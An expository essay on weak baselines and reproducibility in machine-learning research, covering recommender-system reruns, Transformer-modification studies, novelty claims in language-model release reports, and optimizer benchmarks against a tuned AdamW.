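The number *h*, called the shrink term, lowers similarity scores most when they are based on few users and so may be coincidences. With *h* set to zero, two films watched only by the same one user have a similarity of 1, as do two films watched only by the same 100 users. With *h* set to 10, the first pair's similarity drops to 0.09 and the second's only to 0.91. A researcher who leaves *h* at zero is using a weaker baseline than the method allows.

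Neural networks came to dominate research on recommender systems in the 2010s. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched papers from four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 that proposed a neural method for producing a ranked list of recommendations. After asking authors for missing code and data and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce seven of the 18. They reran the original experiments with nearest-neighbour methods and two simple methods based on random walks between users and items, trying 35 combinations of settings for each added method.

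Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The exception, Mult-VAE, was 10 to 20 per cent more accurate than the best simple method. On Netflix data, it also beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011, on one measure, but the two performed about equally on the measure Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had used to tune them.

Several of the wins over neural methods were narrow. On data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, a method called CMN put the right item among its first five suggestions 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for the tuned nearest-neighbour method. CMN's inventors had compared it with a nearest-neighbour method that had no shrink term. A one-point difference is weak evidence that the older method is better, but it undermines a claim that the newer one is an advance. On a third dataset, from the review site Epinions, CMN beat all the personalised baselines, with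 42 per cent against at most 38, but recommending the same most popular items to everybody scored 54 per cent.

Some problems went beyond tuning. The code for two methods used the test data to set the length of training, which gave them an advantage they would not have in use. On the training and test sets its inventors published, SpectralCF was about 50 per cent better than the best simple method. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that popular films were far more common in that test set than they would be after a random division of the data. On new random divisions, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the most popular films. They asked its inventors for an explanation but received none.

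A weak baseline can also mislead later researchers. CVAE, a method from 2017, did outperform its inventors' chosen baseline, CDL, a 2015 neural method from the same family. When each method could suggest 50 scientific articles, CVAE found 7.7 per cent of the articles in users' libraries, and CDL found about 5.4 per cent in its own test. A nearest-neighbour method that also used the articles' text found over 18 per cent in both tests, so CVAE had improved on a method that was already well behind.

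Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did not retune most of the neural methods. They used the settings that the inventors had published for the same data. This is reasonable because inventors have an incentive to choose good settings, but a fresh search might have closed some of the narrow gaps. The result also does not cover the 11 methods they could not reproduce.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019, extended until 2021), a larger version of the study, gave a similar result. It covered 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12. Once the baselines included older machine-learning methods such as SLIM, only Mult-VAE clearly outperformed them, and only on one dataset. Requests for the code of 10 of the 14 other papers received no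 reply. In the same study, NeuMF, a neural method that many later papers used as a baseline, took four hours to train on a dataset of a million film ratings, while a recent linear model trained in about 12 seconds and was more accurate.

### Five years of results on MovieLens

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examined results on one shared dataset, MovieLens 10M, which contains ten million film ratings. The recommender papers in those earlier studies used many different datasets, so the lack of a common test could explain the confusion there. With MovieLens 10M, researchers train on a random 90 per cent of the ratings and predict the rest. They measure the typical error in stars (the root-mean-square error, or RMSE), so lower is better. From 2013 to 2018, papers at leading conferences reported that 11 new methods had lower errors than the older ones.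 Many gave standard deviations to show that the differences were statistically significant.

The main older method was matrix factorization, the operation that Levy and Goldberg had found inside word2vec. It gives each user and each film a vector and predicts a rating from the product of the two, usually with adjustments for generous users and popular films. Its published results looked odd. RSVD and Biased MF are essentially the same method, yet the tables gave one an error of 0.8256 and the other 0.803. The Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of vectors, had been the best form on Netflix's data but was among the worst here.

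Rendle and colleagues ran the old methods again:

| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained by gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA (2017), best of the new methods | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian timeSVD++, which adds dates and viewing history | not reported | 0.7523 |

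Ordinary matrix factorization beat four of the 11 new methods. The Bayesian version beat all of them, though it beat MRMA by only 0.0001. Adding dates, each user's viewing history and each film's audience lowered the error to 0.7485. That is an improvement of about 0.015 on MRMA, compared with the gain of about 0.018 that the new methods had made between 2013 and 2017.

The 0.7485 figure is a less direct comparison than the 0.7633, because the fuller models use information that plain matrix factorization ignores. As in the Netflix contest, Rendle and colleagues also gave these models the list of films each user had rated in the test set, but not the ratings. They report that errors were slightly higher without this information. However, the main ideas behind these models dated from 2008 and 2009, so any of the later authors could have used them as baselines.

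The error also depended on vector size. The two reruns of matrix factorization in the table used vectors with 512 entries. With 64 entries, the version trained by gradient descent had an error of 0.7756, which was still lower than the errors of three of the new methods. Rendle and colleagues did not tune the new methods and say these might also improve with more care. Their experiment shows that the published ranking was wrong, but it does not establish the correct ranking.

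One of the earlier papers gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian method. The rerun's error was 0.056 lower than the published one, a difference more than a hundred times the standard deviation. Repeated runs measure how much a method's results vary with a given set-up, but they don't show whether the set-up is poor.

### The Netflix Prize and the incentive to tune

For comparison, Rendle and colleagues looked at the Netflix Prize, a contest in which the film company offered a million dollars to the first team to reduce the error of its own recommender by 10 per cent, which took about three years. Early entrants also got poor results from matrix factorization, with first reported errors of about 0.94 and 0.93 on the data that Netflix had set aside for practice. Later work on the same basic method brought the error down to 0.8985 on the contest's own test, where errors were typically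 about 0.007 lower than in practice. Allowing for that difference, the method improved by more than 0.02. Late in the contest, the leading teams needed a year to gain 0.01.

Both benchmarks were public and well defined, yet only the contest produced reliable figures for the old method. Rendle and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Contestants benefited from any reduction in error, however old the method, and working on known methods was the surest way to achieve one. Researchers who get a good result from a well-known method earn little credit and may find it hard to publish. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues speculate that reviewers might also criticise a paper without a neural network for failing to use the latest technology.

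The Netflix contest also kept its test answers secret, while anyone could download all the MovieLens ratings. Researchers could therefore have fitted new methods to the MovieLens test data, making those methods look too good. That would not explain why the published errors for matrix factorization trained by gradient descent were 0.803 and 0.8256 when 0.772 was achievable. The contest tested entries on each user's most recent ratings, whereas the MovieLens papers used a random sample. This affects how hard the task is, but the methods that did best in the contest also did best on MovieLens, so it probably doesn't explain the high published errors either.

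The public leaderboard is harder to rule out. A team with an error of 0.93 could see that others were doing much better, whereas an author who got 0.82 on MovieLens could find similar figures in other papers and feel reassured. A leaderboard might have led to better baselines even without a prize, by making poor results visible. The prize also brought far more people to the problem than an ordinary benchmark attracts.

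Skill may also have played a part. Rendle wrote the software library used for the reruns, and Koren had been on the team that won the Netflix Prize. They note that experienced users adjust many things without thinking to report them, such as the order of the training data. But for gradient descent they tried only eight combinations of settings, chosen from values that had worked in papers from 2007 and 2008, which authors in 2013 could also have read. This supports the explanation that few people had an incentive to apply what was already known.

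The word-embedding comparison suggests that incentives don't fully explain weak baselines. Baroni and colleagues wanted the old method to win, yet they left out the settings it needed because nobody had worked out that word2vec's tricks could be applied to older methods. Incentives probably better explain why poor MovieLens baselines went uncorrected for five years than why they were poor in the first place. One contest and one benchmark aren't enough to separate the effect of the reward from that of the leaderboard.

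### Recommender research in 2025 and 2026

Checking earlier results has become more common in the several years since these studies appeared. The main recommender conference, RecSys, opened a track for such work in 2020. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) count 51 papers in the track through 2025, with two in the first year and 22 in the last. Some are widely cited, including one that Steffen Rendle and others published in 2020, which had 365 citations by February 2026. But Said and Bellogín find that the papers mostly rely on the same few datasets and test procedures as the rest of the field. From 2026 the track also requires reproducibility papers to offer new insights beyond a rerun of earlier experiments.

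Weak comparisons have continued in newer branches of the field. *Intent-aware* recommenders try to infer what a user wants at the moment. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) re-examined a group of them and found that none of the papers had released the code for their baselines. Most baselines were themselves recent neural methods, and only a few papers included older methods such as matrix factorization. The researchers feared that progress "may in fact be quite limited", although they thought reproducibility in the field had clearly improved over the past decade.

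Diffusion recommenders borrow a technique from image generators and learn to recover a user's preferences from a noisy version of them. They have a similar problem. According to the survey *Diffusion Models in Recommendation Systems* (2025), one group of researchers ran four of these models several times and found that results varied widely between runs and that some models did worse than simpler baselines. The survey also reports that few studies systematically compare their speed with that of earlier recommenders. In September 2026, *Eval4DiRec* introduced a common framework for testing such models, with public code and data.

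Another study from that month, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), checked a recommender in which a language model works from a written description of each user's tastes. The researchers reproduced the recommender's results and found that it ranked hotels and other TripAdvisor listings well. They could not reproduce two of the methods in the original comparison, PETER+ and PEPLER-MLP, because the official repository contained no code for them.

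## Transformer modifications and the novelty claims of language-model reports

Nearly every large language model is a Transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it, usually with a name and a reported gain. Two studies, from 2021 and 2026, added dozens of these changes to a common codebase and found that most did not help. However, both studies tested the changes with settings chosen for the unmodified Transformer. They may therefore have made the opposite mistake to recommender researchers, who did not tune the older methods.

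### Inside a Transformer

A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block lets a token draw on other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for a token is then a weighted average of the values:

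output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where a = softmax(q·k₁/√d, …, q·kₙ/√d)

Here *d* is the length of the queries and keys. The tokens whose keys best match the query get the largest weights.

The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each block adds its output to its input through what is called a residual connection. A normalization step keeps the numbers in the vectors on a similar scale. Most proposed changes alter the attention, the feed-forward block, the residual connection or the normalization.

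### More than 40 changes in one codebase

By 2021 the most widely used Transformers still closely resembled the original. Narang, Chung and colleagues investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They added more than 40 published changes, one at a time, to a model with 223 million parameters. They trained each version on web text, fine-tuned it on three language tasks, and separately trained it to translate English into German. They used the same settings for nearly all versions and tried to hold either the parameter count or the amount of computation constant. Five short runs of each version showed how much results varied by chance.

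Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small, made the model slower or gave it more parameters, or had been developed in the same codebase that the team used. The small changes included RMSNorm, a simpler normalization, and SwiGLU, which replaces the feed-forward block's single activation with a product, Swish(W₁x)⊙W₂x. SwiGLU lowered the final loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.838 to 1.789 without noticeably slowing the model. Used alone, Swish and GELU did not achieve a lower final loss than ReLU, though both scored higher on at least two of the three fine-tuning tasks.

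Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their code for mistakes. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that many changes probably depend on details of the program in which their inventors tested them. They recommended testing a change in several unrelated codebases and on varied tasks, keeping the settings fixed as far as possible, and reporting the average and spread of several runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found in its ablations that activation functions gave only small gains. Normalization and the choice of optimizer gave larger gains in efficiency, but still less than twofold.

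### Nineteen changes at a larger scale

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (May 2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the 2021 study with larger models and mostly newer changes. They describe 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19 changes. Three of these combine two techniques, and one, GeGLU, was already in the 2021 study.

The researchers trained each 1.2-billion-parameter version once, on the same 23 billion tokens and with the same settings, and averaged its accuracy on 12 standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Three runs of the baseline with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They divided each change's difference from the baseline average by this standard deviation to get a score, *z*, and counted scores beyond ±2 as significant.

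By this standard, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference. The table gives the 12 significant results, in percentage points relative to the baseline, and Zhao and colleagues' results for some of the same changes at 3 billion parameters.

| Change | What it alters | 1.2 billion | *z* | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
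| HybridNorm | Normalizes before attention and after the feed-forward block | +0.7 | +3.2 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes before and after each block | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |
| ReLU² | Squares the output of ReLU | +0.5 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | Reduces attention to distracting tokens | +0.4 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
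| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.5 | −2.5 | Not tried |
| LayerScale | Multiplies each block's output by learned numbers that start near zero | −0.9 | −4.4 | Not tried |
| Hyper-Connections | Uses parallel residual connections | −2.0 | −9.8 | Training failed |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | −6.1 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by text length | −6.2 | −29.9 | Training failed |
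| Sigmoid attention | Replaces the softmax with separate weights | −16.1 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

To allow for lucky results among the 19 tests, Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained statistically significant, as did the five most harmful changes. In the larger model, HybridNorm's training diverged with all three seeds, meaning that the numbers in the network got out of control and the runs failed, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Softpick was the only improvement to pass both the correction and the test in the larger model.

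The baseline already included SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the successes from 2021. A change that works tends to become part of the next baseline, so the few successes in each new batch understate how much the accumulated changes have helped.

Zhao and colleagues also found that loss could be a poor guide to accuracy. Sigmoid attention ended with a loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, yet its average accuracy was 16 points lower. They attribute much of this drop to LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, where accuracy fell from 42 per cent to almost zero. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tests. Together, these figures would lower the average by at most 11 points, so the account must contain an error, although the failure was evidently severe.

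### The cost of leaving new methods untuned

None of the 19 changes was tuned separately. They all used settings from a standard recipe for models like the baseline, which gave the baseline an advantage. A change to normalization, for example, may work best with a different learning rate. HybridNorm failed soon after the learning rate peaked, so a lower peak is an obvious thing to try. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings might have prevented the failures.

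They argue that tuning each change separately would bring back the confusion they were trying to remove. That would be true if the extra tuning went only to the new methods. Tuning every method equally, including the baseline, would keep the comparison fair but require a lot of computation. Each run of the smaller model took 16 hours on eight accelerators, so trying five step sizes for all 20 configurations would take 1,600 hours on the same equipment.

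Narang and colleagues' better defence of fixed settings was that a useful improvement shouldn't depend heavily on them. This is a sensible standard for an engineer adding a change to a working system, but it is less suitable for judging whether an idea has any value.

Their own experiment showed how much settings can matter. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly. The best configuration reduced its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60 per cent of the gap to the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. This improvement was more than twice SwiGLU's gain at the same stage, though part of it came from making the model slightly larger. Only two of the 25 configurations beat the original settings, so a brief search could easily have missed the improvement.

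### How many worthless changes would pass

The *z* scores also understate the uncertainty in the noise floor, because Zhao and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between runs from just three runs. If the true standard deviation were known, a worthless change would pass the ±2 test about 5 per cent of the time, or about once in 19 tests. The paper does not give the error rate when the standard deviation is estimated from three runs, but it can be calculated in a few steps.

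Let σ be the true standard deviation. If a change has no effect, the difference between its single run and the average of three baseline runs has a variance of σ² + σ²/3, or 4σ²/3. Dividing *z* by √(4/3) therefore gives a quantity, *t*, that follows a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of baseline runs. (This assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for each method.) The cutoff of 2 becomes 2/√(4/3), or 1.73. For 2 degrees of freedom, the probability of a result beyond ±*t* is

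1 − t/√(2 + t²)

which is 22.5 per cent at the cutoff. If all 19 changes were worthless, about four of them (19 × 0.225 = 4.3) would still pass on average. The number in any one study could be much higher or lower, because all the comparisons share the same baseline runs. If those three runs happen to land close together, many worthless changes will pass at once.

Leaving aside the five most harmful changes in the table, we would expect about three of the other 14 to pass by chance. Seven passed, so some of the improvements are probably real, but a single run of each isn't enough to tell which.

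With the same formula, Softpick and HybridNorm, the two improvements that had survived Bonferroni correction, no longer do. Their p-values are 0.06 and 0.11 before correction. Only sigmoid attention, SSMax and AttnRes survive, and all three performed worse than the baseline. Softpick has further support from two more seeds run by Zhao and colleagues, which scored 49.05 and 49.31 per cent, both above the best baseline run. A test using all three Softpick runs gives a p-value of 0.005, or 0.10 after correction for 19 tests. Pooling the spread of the three configurations with three runs each (the baseline, Softpick and QK-Norm) would give a steadier estimate of the noise floor and lower the expected number of false alarms from 4.3 to about 2.5.

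The paper also contradicts itself about whether the order of the training data changed between seeds. If the order stayed fixed, the noise floor leaves out the variation that data order causes.

A change may still be useful even if its measured gain is within the noise. Zhao and colleagues tested two of the seven apparently ineffective changes in models with 3 billion parameters, and these ranked first and third among the ten versions that finished training. The best, QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, beat the baseline by 1.7 points. The seven promising changes that finished at this size all beat the baseline by at least 0.9 points. The baseline was trained only once at this size, and an unlucky run would have inflated all seven gains. But the three runs of the smaller baseline differed by less than 0.4 points, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gains unless larger models are much noisier.

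### Changes tested in a different form

The Softpick that passed both tests is not the published function. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, subtract 1 from the exponential of each score, set negative results to zero, and divide by the sum of the absolute values:

max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ|e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n from each, where *n* is the number of tokens, and set negative results to zero. For four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the published formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0. Zhao and colleagues' version gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0, so the second token contributes nothing.

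The two groups also got different results. Zuhri and colleagues found that their function performed about as well as softmax in a model with 340 million parameters but worse on every benchmark in one with 1.8 billion. They had not retuned it for the larger model. The 2026 result is therefore evidence for a related function with the same name, and the published function still has no demonstrated advantage in accuracy at this scale.

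Zhao and colleagues' verdict on Hyper-Connections has a similar problem. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that keeps several copies of each token's vector and learns how to mix them. Zhao and colleagues left out the mixing at the input to each block because their code could not easily support it. In the original experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, freezing the mixing weights raised the loss by 0.021, out of a total gain of about 0.03 over the ordinary model. The missing mixing and the shorter training are more likely explanations for the failure than the one Zhao and colleagues suggest, which is that the method may need a much larger model. They say that its inventors reported gains at 671 billion parameters, but Zhu and colleagues reported gains at 1 billion and 7 billion, after training on 500 billion tokens.

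### Gains that appear only with longer training

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran into the limits of short tests with a change called Canon layers. They give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If hₜ is the vector of token *t*, the layer computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

where the *w*'s are learned. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu then trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. The change now added 0.8 to 1.5 points to an average of 13 benchmarks. At each combination of model size and training length, even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them.

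Allen-Zhu tuned the step size for every model, including the baseline. The 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 2.5 points higher than a Transformer that Nvidia had trained with the same size, data and number of tokens, so a weak baseline is an unlikely explanation for the gain. But Allen-Zhu invented the change being tested. The tested version also altered how the model represents word order, so the gain can only be attributed to the two changes together. The longer experiments used better data too, so it is unclear whether the data or the extra training made the effect visible. Training on 100 billion tokens had not been enough to reveal the effect, and Zhao and colleagues used less than a quarter as many.

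Canon layers are partly a new name for short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens and had appeared in earlier models such as H3 and Primer. Allen-Zhu credits both models and places the convolutions at up to four points in each layer, three of which earlier designs had rarely used. A well-tuned comparison supports the effect of this variation.

### What model developers claim as new

A company or research group that releases a language model usually publishes a technical report describing it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (November 2026) examined what such reports present as new and whether they include tests of it, a question taken from the critics of metaheuristics. The study covers 40 reports, drawn at random from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of Hugging Face transformers, a widely used library of model code.

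Twelve of the reports claim no new architecture or training method. The other 28 contain 73 such claims, with the following evidence:

| Evidence in the report | Claims |
|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, with and without the new part | 19 (26%) |
| Comparison that also changed other things | 20 (27%) |
| No comparison | 34 (47%) |

Eleven of the 28 reports include a controlled comparison for at least one claim, and four include one for every claim. Türkoğlu found no clear trend over time. Only four of the 40 reports mention more than one training run or give a spread, and all four date from before 2024. In eight reports, the developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own.

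An untested claim may still be true, and a report can help people choose a model without explaining which part made it good. But given the two Transformer studies, it is risky to assume that a change helped just because a successful model includes it. Türkoğlu suspects that incentives contribute to untested claims, since a named change gives developers something to announce, while a controlled test uses computing power that could improve the model. The study did not measure this. Release reports appear without peer review, so reviewers' taste for novelty can't be the direct cause.

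Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately and supplied a quotation for each judgement. A script checked that the quotations were genuine. The two models agreed fairly well on the evidence for the 51 claims that both had listed (a kappa of 0.67), but another 53 claims appeared on only one list. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled the disagreements and decided which of those 53 to keep. It made the final decision on 33 of the 73 claims in the final set, including seven of the 19 with controlled comparisons. No person has checked the coding yet, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the number of claims with controlled comparisons would have to nearly double to make up a majority.

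### Shared code and new names

Türkoğlu also counted the new architectures in the library whose code reused at least two of three core parts (attention, the feed-forward block and the layer that joins them) from another model. There were two out of 15 in 2023, 17 out of 30 in 2024 and 39 out of 48 in 2025. Llama, Meta's family of open models, was the most common source, with 47 architectures using its parts.

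These figures exaggerate the change in design. Around 2024 the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of existing ones, in what they call modular files. Some of the rise therefore reflects how they write code, and we can't tell from the counts how much. Shared code also doesn't prove that a model contains nothing new. In the library, Qwen3's attention differs from Llama's by QK-Norm, which takes two added and two changed lines, and by an optional feature that is off by default. QK-Norm was one of the more promising changes in the 2026 experiments.

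Türkoğlu checked for renaming and found little evidence that developers hide old techniques behind new names. The language models proposed five cases, but two were not renamings and none hid the technique's origin. Falcon's developers, for example, used "multigroup" for grouped-query attention, a known way to save memory, but gave the usual name and credited the source in the same sentence. Mamba's developers explained that they preferred "selection" to "gating" because the older term had too many meanings.

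This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks because the search covered only new names for techniques that the language-model report itself describes as already known. It would normally miss cases where a developer concealed an old technique or had never heard of it. The search does show that some developers rename components openly. Finding the missed cases would require comparing each supposedly new component with earlier papers, as critics did for the grey wolf optimizer.

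### Seven rules for release reports

Türkoğlu proposes that developers who publish a report on a new model should:

1. Compare the model with and without each new part, or say that they did not.
2. Report more than one run, or say that there was only one.
3. Rerun competing models under the same test conditions, and mark any scores copied from elsewhere.
4. Make the model available for outside testing and report any results from third parties.
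5. Disclose the mixture of training data, the number of tokens and the computing power used.
6. Separate new parts from adopted ones, give the origin of each adopted part, and put the established name next to any new name.
7. Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar open model.

Developers can satisfy several of these rules with a single sentence. They may still be reluctant to add it, because a claim marked as untested looks weaker than one with no mention of tests. Using the established name, as in the sixth rule, would make the earlier work easier to find, but developers can do this only if they know that the work exists.

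Türkoğlu scored the 40 reports on the first five rules. Twenty-four met none of them, and no report met more than three. Türkoğlu scored the first rule more strictly than it was written, giving no credit for admitting that no test had been run. One of the highest-scoring reports was for OLMoE, an open model. Its developers tested all four of their claims with controlled comparisons, ran the evaluations themselves, and disclosed their data and computing power, but did not say how many training runs they had made.

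## Training optimizers: claimed speedups against a tuned baseline

The developers of a language model choose an *optimizer*, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the model's weights. A faster one would save a lot of money. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, accounted for over 95 per cent of the cost of DeepSeek V3, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. The gains were much smaller in benchmarks against a properly tuned AdamW, although one family of newer optimizers kept a real advantage.

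### What AdamW does

For each weight *w*, AdamW keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. At each step it computes

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, or step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps across weights. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, then *m* and √v are both 0.001 and their ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a weight whose gradient stays at 10, so both weights move equally far. The last term is weight decay, which AdamW applies separately from the rescaling.

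The user also chooses how quickly old gradients fade from the two averages, how much text goes into each step (the batch size) and how the learning rate changes during training. The learning rate usually rises during a short warm-up and later falls towards zero.

### Ten rivals and a tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues found that many papers took AdamW's settings from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. When they changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

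They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using between 20 and 160 tokens of text per parameter. They tuned each optimizer separately, in three stages:

1. For six combinations of model size and training length, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They worked out which settings had to change with scale and tuned only those for six more combinations. AdamW had four such settings. Muon, one of the newer optimizers, had only the learning rate.
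3. They fitted curves to the best values and used them to predict good settings for 1.2 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues ran a full search for AdamW at the largest size and found that the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They did not run this check for other optimizers, so Muon's predicted settings could be slightly worse than they assumed.

Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. This supports the objection to the Transformer studies that tested every change with the baseline's settings.

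Wen and colleagues measured speedup in tokens. A speedup of 1.4 means AdamW would need 140 billion tokens to reach the loss that the other optimizer reaches with 100 billion.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS and Cautious AdamW | 2 | Under 1.2 on average |
| SOAP | 1.4 | About 1.3 up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |
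| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 at 1.2 billion |

The SOAP paper tuned AdamW independently, and its claimed speedup came closest to the measured one. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its baseline was still weak because its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been.

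SOAP, Muon and two other optimizers in the study are *matrix-based*. AdamW rescales each weight separately, whereas these methods treat a layer's weights as a matrix and multiply its gradient by other matrices. They beat all the other optimizers in models of up to half a billion parameters, with a top speedup of 1.4 at 0.1 billion. At 1.2 billion the top speedup fell to 1.1, and NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW based on an idea from 2016, did about as well. The lower loss no longer brought better results on standard tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2 per cent and Muon 67.0. Wen and colleagues used fitted curves to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

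They also warn against comparing optimizers before training ends. As the learning rate falls, the loss curves of two optimizers may cross several times. Some settings make the loss drop quickly at first and then level off, so a researcher who stops halfway may pick the worse optimizer.

ICLR accepted Wen and colleagues' paper, which proposes no new optimizer, for its 2026 conference. A paper can therefore succeed there without a new method, at least when it overturns claims about a method that nearly everyone uses.

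### A second benchmark with different winners

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, testing 11 methods in models of 124 to 720 million parameters. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. In the largest models, the methods that performed best were MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of the gradients to AdamW. Both beat SOAP and the best version of Muon by a noticeable margin.

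This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' ranking, in which MARS trailed the matrix-based methods. They did not test AdEMAMix, but that can't explain the disagreement about MARS. Batch size may explain part of it. When Semenov and colleagues trained their smallest model with 16,000 tokens per step, MARS performed poorly, but it improved greatly with eight times as many. Training length also affected the ranking. With the smaller batches, Muon with weight decay was best in the shortest runs, but AdamW had nearly caught up by the end of the longer ones. Semenov and colleagues tuned each method at one training length and mostly reused those settings for the others, which could also have changed the order.

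Both benchmarks show that AdamW is easy to underestimate. Semenov and colleagues found that in long runs, the common setting of β₂ = 0.95 gave worse results than 0.999, which averages squared gradients over more steps. Anyone who used the common value in a long experiment would have weakened their baseline without noticing.

### The same update under three names

Muon has attracted the most interest of the matrix-based methods. Its central operation had already appeared in Shampoo and spectral descent, so it is a good test of what counts as renaming.

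Let *G* be the gradient for one layer's weight matrix, with singular value decomposition *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of *V*. The diagonal matrix Σ has positive diagonal entries called singular values, which measure how strong the gradient is in each direction.

Shampoo, which dates from 2018, adds up GGᵀ and GᵀG over the course of training and uses the totals to rescale the gradient from both sides. If it uses only the current step, the update is

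(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

Since UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices, GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and GᵀG = VΣ²Vᵀ. Raising them to the power −1/4 gives UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The update then becomes

UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ · UΣVᵀ · VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UΣ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

UVᵀ omits the singular values, so every direction counts equally. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimizer of the same name for the hidden layers of neural networks. The optimizer averages recent gradients (momentum), then approximates UVᵀ for that average. Without momentum, the matrix it approximates is exactly Shampoo's single-step update.

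Spectral descent gives another derivation of UVᵀ. It uses the change Δ that lowers the loss most, with a penalty on the largest singular value of Δ. If that value is *s*, the drop in loss predicted from the gradient is at most *s* times the sum of *G*'s singular values, and Δ = −sUVᵀ achieves it. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) proved the connection with Shampoo and credited Carlson and colleagues' 2015 work on spectral descent. It also noted that Adam without its averages uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as earlier researchers had shown.

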